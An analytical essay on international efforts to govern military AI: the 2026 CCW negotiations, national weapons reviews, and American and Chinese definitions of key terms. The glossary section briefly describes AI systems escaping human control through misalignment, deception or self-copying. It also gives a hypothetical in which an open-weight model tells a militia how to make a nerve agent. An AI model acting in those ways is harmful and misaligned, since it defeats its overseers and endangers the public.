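On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The result was 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China, which has its own five criteria for unacceptable autonomous weapons, abstained.

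The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Two EU diplomats later said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States were resisting binding rules, according to a Politico report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only two of those six had voted no.

Delegates went to Geneva with three competing plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate that allowed two years. The United States proposed a five-year process in a working paper of 4 November. The United States preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody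 had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Plan | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft mandate | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

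Russia had told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because existing law applied in full. It had also said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal sessions. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

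Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its latest count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Without the list, we can't tell how many of them are among the convention's 128 parties, since the August count included some states outside the convention. Even so, the number suggests that a clear majority was willing to negotiate. Some governments took a middle position. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

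On the last night, the majority accepted weaker wording to reach consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to the treaty side, traces the changes. On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol". This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

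The adopted mandate runs to 2028, when the expert group will report to the convention's parties. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It has agreed on elements and will now write the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the elements in the September report. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

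Delegates left open the main questions of whether the text will be binding, whether it will prohibit any weapon, and whether IHL needs new rules at all. The group is to address the first question in a recommendation in 2028. The consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States could again block a protocol.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The October vote suggests that a proposal could pass in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and its effect on armed groups would depend on its wording. 日本時事新聞 writes that if Japan joined and China, North Korea and Russia stayed out, Japan would accept limits on its own weapons while theirs remained unrestricted.

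## The case against new agreements

The American and Russian delegations in Geneva both argued that existing law is enough. They may be right, even though both governments want to keep their weapons unrestricted. International humanitarian law already governs every weapon, including those not yet invented, as the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Armies that take the law seriously already check new weapons against it, more strictly than outsiders tend to assume. A new agreement would change little for them, and armies that ignore the law would ignore the agreement too. A similar worry led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to give notice in 2025 that they would leave the Anti-Personnel Mine Convention. Russia had never joined it and could use mines that they had given up.

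No government in Geneva disputes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether its general standards give enough guidance. An attacker must take "feasible" precautions, for example, but no rule states how long a weapon may search for a target. One legal office could in good faith allow a weapon ten minutes, and another could allow the same weapon two hours. Opponents of a treaty see nothing wrong with this, since the safe search time depends on where the weapon is flying, as with the Harpy. That is a good argument against setting a fixed time in a treaty. It is weaker against the Geneva drafts, which would require states to set their own limits.

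### How states review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

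Suppose an army wants to buy a flying munition that finds armoured vehicles with a camera and attacks them. Its lawyers first check whether any treaty bans the weapon, and none does. They then ask whether it is unlawful by nature, because it causes unnecessary suffering or because nobody can direct it at a particular kind of military target. The warhead is ordinary, so the answer depends on how often the software confuses tanks with tractors, which the lawyers need test results to judge. Finally, they consider how the army expects to use it. They might approve it for open desert, refuse it for farmland at harvest time, and limit each search to twenty minutes. Their approval does not make any particular attack lawful, so the commander must still apply the laws of war to each one.

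The American procedure for autonomous weapons adds two reviews by senior officials. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three officials to approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing.

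The directive also addresses when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one, which Article 36 leaves open. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved, the weapon needs both senior reviews again. An army that updated the tank-hunting munition to recognise lorries would probably have to repeat them.

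Treaty opponents have a point about strictness. According to an essay in Lawfare, many people, including some inside the Pentagon, believe the directive bans certain weapons. It bans none, but it subjects some weapons to more scrutiny than others.

The US directive also has large gaps. Its senior reviews do not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming drones or missiles. Senior officials can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes. The directive excludes cyber tools, mines and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover decision-support systems that propose targets. It does not cover the CIA either, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*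 (2023).

The exclusion of decision support matters more as armies use AI to choose targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. It is unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the school. Opponents of new agreements could fairly reply that IHL already obliged the attackers to verify the target, and that another rule would not have corrected the data. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the most important software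 in current use is not subject to the strictest review.

### Reviews that outsiders cannot read

Governments rarely publish the results of their weapons reviews, which is the strongest objection to relying on national review. Article 36 contains no duty to publish, sets up no body to check the work, and leaves each state to design its own procedure. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a standing procedure. The reviewing lawyers work for the government that wants the weapon, and although they may still be rigorous, other states have no way to tell.

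The United States is more open than most countries because it publishes its directive, but it discloses much less about what the directive has led to. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Harvard clinic concluded that nobody appeared ever to have used the senior review. If so, outsiders could not tell whether no proposed weapon had needed it or officials had found ways around it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still mostly unwilling to explain how it applies the reviews.

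Official summaries can also be misleading. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a weapon can meet that standard without anyone approving each attack. But a defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

A state can also change its own rules whenever it likes. As of March 2026, the latest version of the Pentagon's directive dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, so its wording alone does not show whether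 the new rules will be looser.

The deadline for the update was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and there seems to have been no public report of a new version by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without announcing it. For now, outsiders can judge only the 2023 version.

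Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger to American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' judgement over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He may be right about reliability, but a reliable weapon can still be used in the wrong place, and legal reviews are meant in large part to prevent that.

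Frequent revision also has an advantage over a treaty. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that with American policy on military AI, "six months later it's outdated". States can take years to amend a treaty, while the Pentagon could now correct its directive every year, or weaken it just as quickly. Congress may take away some of that freedom. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a draft defence bill from June would write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The testing office that would check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

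### What states declined to sign in A Coruña

If national review is as strict as its defenders believe, a voluntary text calling for such reviews should require very little extra work from a careful military. The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced such a text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), which does not ban or limit any weapon. It invites states to conduct legal reviews, test systems against defined uses, keep audit trails and "consider" risk assessments before deployment. It also encourages them to share their methods for legal review and risk assessment where national security allows, and to think about arrangements for crisis communication.

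Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed at the summit, according to ThePrint. By July the official list of signatories, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 names. It includes Britain, France, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine, but not China, India, Israel, Russia or the United States. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed earlier summit texts.

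The researcher Yasmin Afina told ThePrint that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, blames the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, arguing that neither will give up a technological advantage for the sake of precaution. This explains the refusal to sign this text less well than it would explain a refusal to sign a ban, because the text does not require signatories to give up any technology and the Pentagon already does much of what it recommends. Ukraine signed while fighting a war in which it depends on drones, which suggests that the military disadvantage of signing is small.

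### Restraint when an armed group signs nothing

A simple model makes it easier to judge the claim that an agreement would bind only the law-abiding. States A and B each decide whether to field a new autonomous weapon or hold it back. In each pair of numbers, the first is the value A places on the outcome and the second is the value B places on it.

| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
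| A fields | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by fielding the weapon and 3 by holding back. If B fields it, A gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by fielding the weapon whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

A signed promise does not change these numbers, so opponents distrust promises that nobody can check. Detection can change the result if the rivalry continues for years. Suppose A cheats in secret and gains 1 a year until B finds out. After that, both field the weapon, and A loses 1 a year compared with keeping the agreement. If A values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, cheating for *k* years benefits A only when 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> is below one half, so A would have to hide the cheating for at least seven years. A might be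 able to hide a software setting for that long, but not a new type of warship.

An armed group that signs nothing might also attack both states. If its attacks lower each state's payoff by 1 whatever A and B choose, mutual restraint is worth 2 to each state and mutual fielding 1. The differences between the payoffs in the table stay the same, so the group's refusal to sign gives A and B no new reason to arm against each other.

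The result changes if the weapon also protects against the group. Suppose a state that has fielded the weapon still loses 1 from the attacks, but a state that has held it back loses 3.

| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 3 |
| A fields | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

Both states now prefer mutual fielding to mutual restraint, so even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave them worse off. This happens when the extra loss each state suffers from the group under restraint exceeds 1, which is how much more each gets from mutual restraint (3) than from mutual fielding (2) in the first table. If the extra loss is smaller, the agreement is still worth having, but it is worth less and cheating is more tempting. The figures are invented, but the same comparison applies to any figures with this pattern. The group weakens the case for restraint only where restraint also weakens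 the states' defences against it.

Some of the proposed measures would make military bases harder to defend. A rule that a person must approve every shot could leave a base helpless against thirty small drones arriving together. The ICRC's suggested limit to "military objectives by nature" would rule out autonomous attacks on the ordinary pickup trucks from which a militia fires mortars. A ban on weapons that fire when they detect a person would weaken defences less, since a sentry gun would remain lawful if a soldier decided when it fired. The base would, however, need more soldiers awake at night.

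Long mandatory testing could also leave a base exposed while it waits for equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports on a September 2026 memo in which Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Hegseth wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defences against drones. The same memo assigns a counter-drone task force to keep shared hazard assessments and technical data for safety reviews. Some of the time saved could therefore come from not repeating work, and a common assessment method might also help allies avoid repeating each other's work.

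Treaty drafters can reduce these drawbacks with exemptions. The American directive exempts supervised defences against incoming drones from senior review, and a treaty could exempt the same systems from its limits. An exemption for any weapon that a state says it needs against armed groups would be much riskier, because a rival would have to trust the state to use the weapon only against those groups.

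The other measures do not weaken defences. Agreeing on a list of terms takes no weapon out of service. Promising to telephone when a drone strays across a border doesn't either, provided that the call stays between the two governments and does not reveal to the group where patrols fly. The first table does not fit these cases, because a state gains little by being alone in refusing to report accidents, and it risks a war that neither side wants. The argument that agreements bind only the law-abiding has little force here. Washington and Beijing seem to accept this in practice, since in September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, seven months after both had declined to sign a text recommending that states consider such arrangements.

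## Can rival states agree on what the words mean?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September will be of little use until officials on both sides agree on what an AI incident is. American and Chinese experts have worked on such terms for years in a Track II dialogue run since 2019 by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Each team wrote its own glossary, but they have not produced a common one. The two glossaries cover many of the same terms but differ on some of the words that matter most for an agreement.

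### Why the two teams wrote separate glossaries

Brookings published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, and Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese counterpart, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*, the same year. The teams wanted each side to understand exactly what the other meant by a word, even if they used it differently. This aim is more modest than Shanahan's agreed lexicon and easier to reach. Experts who have to sign a common definition will bargain over every word, because a rival might one day hold their country to it, but they give very little away by explaining how people at home use a term.

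Most of the risk terms came later. At the dialogue's twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and then each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary that March and one more on 20 January 2026. A Chinese entry on loss of control, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), appeared on the same day, so the new American term was probably also loss of control. Ten terms in seventeen months is slow, given that the two sides did not have to agree on definitions.

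Neither glossary is official. Brookings says its definitions are not authoritative and that government policy will supersede them. But both teams relied heavily on official texts. The American team took its definition of autonomous weapons from Pentagon directive 3000.09, while the Chinese team drew on a People's Liberation Army dictionary, national standards and a paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022. The Chinese team also included two researchers from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The glossaries are therefore fairly good evidence of how the two militaries use these words.

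The two teams nearly agree on a word's meaning when little depends on it. Both describe an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system that carries out missions with no operator on board. But the American entry excludes missiles, and another American entry defines a guided missile as an "unmanned vehicle". A loitering munition circles like a drone and then dives on its target like a missile, so an American official could classify it either way.

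### One munition under two definitions

The American glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them.

The Chinese glossary has no equivalent definition. Its entry on autonomous weapons quotes the 2022 paper. The paper argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain", as in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern, and that general bans could undermine countries' legitimate defences. China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it is fully autonomous, nobody can stop it once it is active, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves by learning in ways that exceed human prediction.

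Suppose an army has a loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars, picks one, and attacks it unless the operator sends an abort signal. The munition is autonomous under the American definition, even though the operator can abort the attack. Because the operator can stop it, it does not count as unacceptable under the Chinese list.

| Feature of an "unacceptable" weapon | With the abort link | Without it |
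|---|---|---|
| Carries a lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| Allows no human intervention at any point in the mission | No | Yes |
| Leaves no way to stop it after activation | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
| Learns and expands its functions beyond human prediction | No | No |

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features to be classed as unacceptable, although the Chinese text adds that the features are "not limited to" these five. On that reading, the version of the munition without the link is still outside the unacceptable class. It is not acceptable either, because acceptable weapons must allow people to intervene at any time. The Chinese glossary does not specify what states should do with a weapon that belongs to neither class.

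An enemy could also jam the abort link during flight. The list does not specify whether "no means to terminate" refers to the weapon's design or to what its operator can do at that moment. Where both sides use electronic warfare, the table column a munition belongs in could change while it is in the air.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and IHL already forbids indiscriminate ones. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons while giving up little or nothing. The American definition covers far more weapons, but the Pentagon uses it to decide which ones need senior review, not which to prohibit. If the two presidents announced that they would "restrict autonomous weapons", they could mean almost entirely different weapons.

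The Chinese terms are sometimes stricter than the American ones. In the American glossary, meaningful human control requires trained operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, using a weapon designed and tested for effective control. A crew and its weapon could arguably meet all these conditions before launch. The Chinese team points out that the phrase is not an official military term, but interprets it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, including just before a strike. The munition with the abort link would probably pass the American test but would fail the Chinese one, because its operator can object to an attack but doesn't have to approve it. If both countries signed a pledge of meaningful human control, each could therefore sincerely accuse the other of breaking it.

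### What counts as losing control

The American team uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. This could happen because the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or because it can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry. Li found no established definition of loss of control in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one, based on the general meaning of "control" and a Chinese AI safety framework. Under Li's definition, people have lost control of an AI system if it does not operate in line with their intended objectives, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

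The first half of this definition covers many ordinary errors. If a surveillance drone mistakes one valley for another and crosses a border, it has failed to do what its operators intended, so it is out of control under Li's definition even if they can still recall it. It is not out of control under the American definition, because its operators can still direct it.

Li's entry also covers a danger that the American one leaves out. Quoting the same framework, Tsinghua CISS includes "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, with terrorists among those who might acquire them. For example, a militia might download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can run, and ask it how to make a nerve agent. If the model answered correctly, it would be doing what its user wanted. An American expert would probably call this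 misuse, but under the Chinese definition it is a loss of control because the authorities have failed to contain dangerous knowledge.

In this case the two governments want much the same thing. Bessent has said that one purpose of the official talks is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But if the two sides agreed to report "loss-of-control incidents" to each other, China might expect a call about the militia while American officials believed they had nothing to report. Parallel glossaries are most useful for misunderstandings like this, which both sides can correct without giving anything up.

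Translation adds another problem. In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, criticised the US military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Tencent News' headline, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, uses the word *shikong*, which CISS translates as "loss of control", but the headline's English version has "technological runaway". Jiang was objecting to a military that puts too few limits on AI, but an American official who looked up "loss of control" in the Brookings glossary would get a different idea of the complaint.

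The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, Xiao Qian prints the English terms beside the Chinese to distinguish them. Xiao argues that the shift from safety to security, as when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, has weakened international cooperation. Xiao's Chinese term for "AI security" conveys some of this criticism to Chinese readers, because it is closer to "securitisation", the treatment of an issue as a matter of national security.

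### How large is a catastrophe?

The American glossary also puts numbers in its definitions, which diplomats usually avoid. A risk is catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to 20% or more of a country's people, or would at once put 50% or more of its infrastructure or liveable environment out of use, even temporarily. The definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world.

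These thresholds exclude most of the disasters that the dialogue is trying to prevent, although numbers do make a definition easier to apply. Twenty per cent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States, 280 million in China and fewer than 600,000 in Lithuania. A nuclear strike that was triggered by a faulty warning system and killed five million people in Shanghai would not count as catastrophic unless it also disabled half of China's infrastructure. A naval war that started by accident and killed 50,000 sailors would not count either. A cyberattack that shut down most of a country's infrastructure for a day would count even if nobody died, because the infrastructure test has no minimum duration.

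The American threshold for existential risk is also unusual, though clear enough. An event that permanently harmed a fifth of humanity and spared everyone else would qualify, while many writers reserve the term for extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. CNAS (2024), the think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's proposals, had complained of a divisive and confusing debate over how to distinguish severe AI hazards.

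The glossary has a separate term for dangerous events below these thresholds, an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one form, a government's use of military AI leaves governments unsure which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side's actions are deliberate. This description fits accidents at sea or along a border much better, and it requires no minimum number of deaths. But it would be awkward to use on a hotline, because a government would have to admit that it did not know what its own actions might lead to.

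### When engineers and diplomats use the same word

Experts can disagree about these words even within one government. The Pentagon describes responsible AI in different terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency whose definitions much of American industry follows. *Summary of A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon adopt six of NIST's terms, such as "robustness", and adapt three of its own. The Pentagon would keep only "responsible" and "traceable" as distinctly military terms.

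The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held a webinar on this problem on 7 May 2026, with support from South Korea and more than 160 participants. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*, the summary by the moderator, Ulysse Richard (2026), lists disputed terms including trust, reliability, accuracy, predictability, autonomy, human-machine teaming, meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement. Some panellists argued that engineers narrow a term until they can measure it, whereas lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation. AI developers have also given new meanings to older engineering terms, including "safety".

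The panellists gave particular attention to accuracy and predictability. In AI research, accuracy is the share of test examples that a model answers correctly. In the debate on autonomous weapons, predictability means that people can anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances where they expect to use it.

An example shows the difference. Suppose engineers test target-recognition software on 1,000 images, 980 of desert and 20 of snow. The software gets 970 of the desert images right and every snow image wrong. Its accuracy is 97%, which sounds good enough to a commander preparing for winter in Finland, but the software could be useless there.

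A weapon can also be inaccurate but predictable. If the engineers report that the software always fails in snow, the commander can keep it out of snow. A delegation that offers a high accuracy score as evidence of predictability has not shown where the weapon will fail, which people need to know before launch. An army cannot assume that a weapon that worked in sand will work in snow. One panellist went further and said that neural networks do not generalise beyond their training data, but this is too strong as a general claim.

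The Chinese and American definitions of "transparency" also differ. The Chinese glossary says that transparency helps people understand how an AI system works, but that it "shall not be harmful to national interests". The American entry has no such condition, although the Pentagon withholds plenty of information about its weapons. If both countries promised transparency about military AI, China could refuse a request for information on grounds of national interest and still meet its own experts' definition. The webinar's panellists also accepted that military transparency differs from the civilian kind. One suggested that it should enable particular institutions to hold developers and users to account, rather than inform the public.

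Richard also reports the complaint that delegates can agree on a text and still disagree about what its words require. Turkey's statement on human control in Geneva in September is an example. Diplomats often choose a phrase because both sides can accept it. A lexicon that defined the phrase might give the agreement substance, but it might also prevent the two sides from agreeing at all.

The panellists wanted a taxonomy that governments would endorse, with each concept broken down by function, domain and scale. For example, "human oversight" could mean something different for a logistics program than for a missile battery. They also noted that nobody has yet set out acceptable risk thresholds for military AI.

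### Can new terms weaken old law?

States already have an agreed vocabulary for some of these dangers in the law of war. In *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (2025), Keketso Kgomosotho, a technology lawyer and doctoral fellow at the University of Vienna, warns that new terms can weaken that vocabulary. Kgomosotho wrote the note for the independent commission that the first REAIM summit created.

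One of Kgomosotho's examples is "unintended engagements", the Pentagon directive's term for force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive aims to minimise the chance of such engagements. Kgomosotho argues that most, if not all, of them would be indiscriminate attacks, which IHL prohibits outright. A promise to minimise them suggests that some are acceptable. "Bias mitigation" raises the same worry, because human rights treaties oblige states to eliminate discrimination, not just reduce it.

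This worry has precedents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some governments defended strikes abroad by arguing that the state where an armed group was based was "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. The spread of armed drones brought "signature strikes", attacks on people whose behaviour matched a pattern even if nobody knew who they were. Kgomosotho notes that more than two decades later, states still disagree about whether these terms describe anything lawful.

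Some legal scholars reply that IHL already allows for honest mistakes, so naming them does not weaken the law. Kgomosotho answers that the law excuses a mistake that a reasonable commander could have made in good faith after taking all feasible precautions. That test concerns human judgement, while an autonomous weapon's error comes from the limits of the machine that people delegated the decision to.

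Kgomosotho's answer is convincing when an army knew about the weakness and used the weapon anyway, but less so when applied to every unintended engagement. If a guided missile's fin breaks and the missile hits a house, the crew still directed the attack at a military objective, and the law does not treat every such accident as an indiscriminate attack. Investigators need a neutral term for what happened before they know whether anyone broke the law. A risk lexicon could provide one and state that the term does not determine whether an attack was lawful.

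Kgomosotho recommends that states keep to the language of treaties they have ratified. In *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, written for the same commission, Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025) want more technical definitions, because a rule fails if its terms miss some of the systems it should cover. For example, a ban that defined AI as software that learns from its user's data would not cover software that follows fixed rules. A ban on explicitly programmed behaviour might miss a drone swarm, in which each drone follows simple rules but the group does something nobody programmed.

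Prestes and colleagues recommend ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and the relations between them that a computer can process. The engineering association IEEE began work on a robotics ontology in 2010 and published it in 2015. In a later standard, published in 2021, a robot is a kind of agent, an agent applies a plan, and the plan must satisfy norms. Brazil proposed that standard in Geneva in 2024 as one basis for confidence-building measures. The existing standards are generic, as Prestes and colleagues acknowledge, and someone would still have to write the military part.

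More precise definitions help when states misunderstand each other, but often they understand each other and want different things. The Chinese delegation in Geneva presumably knows what the American definition of an autonomous weapon covers, and prefers its own. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that states now compete over how to define AI risk. In Dong's account, American warnings about the most advanced models make American companies essential partners in controlling them, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong, who has tried to define such terms as a member of the Chinese glossary team, concludes that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary.

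A record of disagreements may be more useful to negotiators than a compromise definition. The *Lexicon*, from India's RRU Centre for International Law, documents what states in the Geneva expert group mean by key terms, without proposing agreed meanings. A diplomat can use it to find out before signing that another government understands a phrase differently. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries do the same for the United States and China.

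### What earlier glossaries changed

The best evidence that rivals can agree on definitions comes from nuclear weapons. American and Chinese scientists first compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. According to the US National Academies, this led to an official glossary by Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the P5). The five set up a working group in 2011, China coordinated the work from 2012, and the first edition appeared in 2015 (P5, *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*, 2022). In Beijing in January 2019, they agreed on a second phase. China submitted the new edition on behalf of all five at the end of 2021 (P5, 2021).

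Three rival powers endorsed the same definitions twice, with help from unofficial work. They also had decades of nuclear treaties and doctrine to draw on. Negotiators on military AI have no such treaty to start from, and the definitions of key terms could still determine which weapons a treaty restricts.

The nuclear glossary seems to have had little effect beyond standardising vocabulary. Des Browne, who first suggested the five-power talks in 2008 as British defence secretary, assessed them for the European Leadership Network (2020). He listed the common definitions among the results but credited separate consultations on nuclear doctrine with practical help in managing security. He also called the group "a cartel" and was disappointed by the lack of progress towards disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons shared his frustration and turned to a treaty banning them. Supporters of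 binding limits on military AI could fairly cite this as a warning that great powers can spend a decade refining their terms without giving up their arsenals.

American and Russian experts tried something similar for cyber conflict. In April 2011 the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and an institute at Moscow State University published definitions of 20 terms. They defined "cyberspace", for instance, as "an electronic medium" for information, according to Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011). Karl Rauscher, who led the American side, called the terms a "prerequisite for rules of the road for cyber conflict" in EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*. EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* later added 20 more.

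The two governments agreed in 2013 on hotlines and notifications for cyber incidents, but there is no evidence that the glossary led to this agreement. In May 2016, experts from both countries were still discussing which cyber terms were critical, according to the Russian International Affairs Council (2016). Russian intelligence officers were hacking the Democratic Party that spring, and they knew the Americans would object even without a better definition of a cyberattack.

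The European Union and the United States had an easier task because they are allies and were defining terms for civilian AI, so the wording did not affect any weapons. They published a joint list of AI terms through their Trade and Technology Council in 2023 and revised it in 2024. Agreeing on terms did not lead them to agree on rules, as the EU went on to adopt a comprehensive AI law and the United States did not.

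### How to tell whether a lexicon works

Supporters of a risk lexicon need a better measure of success than a published list of terms. They could start by testing whether people in different countries apply the terms in the same way. An unofficial China–Europe dialogue, which Tsinghua CISS summarised in April 2026, discussed a suitable scenario in which a military decision-support system misidentifies civilian ships and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it.

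American and Chinese naval officers who had no part in writing the lexicon could test it by sorting 40 short descriptions of such incidents, written in their own languages, into four categories: malfunction, operator error, unauthorised use and deliberate attack. If they chose at random, they would agree on about ten. If they agree on 18 without the lexicon and 33 with it, the definitions help somewhat. If agreement barely rises, the shared wording has not produced a common understanding. The set should include hard cases, such as a munition with a jammed abort link or a drone that went off course but remained under its operator's command.

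A high score would show only that officers can classify an incident when they know the facts. In a crisis they would know much less, and Tsinghua CISS has published a warning that AI may make a malfunction harder to tell from an attack. A duty officer can use a definition to work out which missing facts to ask for, such as whether the operator can still stop the weapon. A more realistic exercise would give each team only some of the facts and test whether the agreed terms help them reach the right conclusion sooner.

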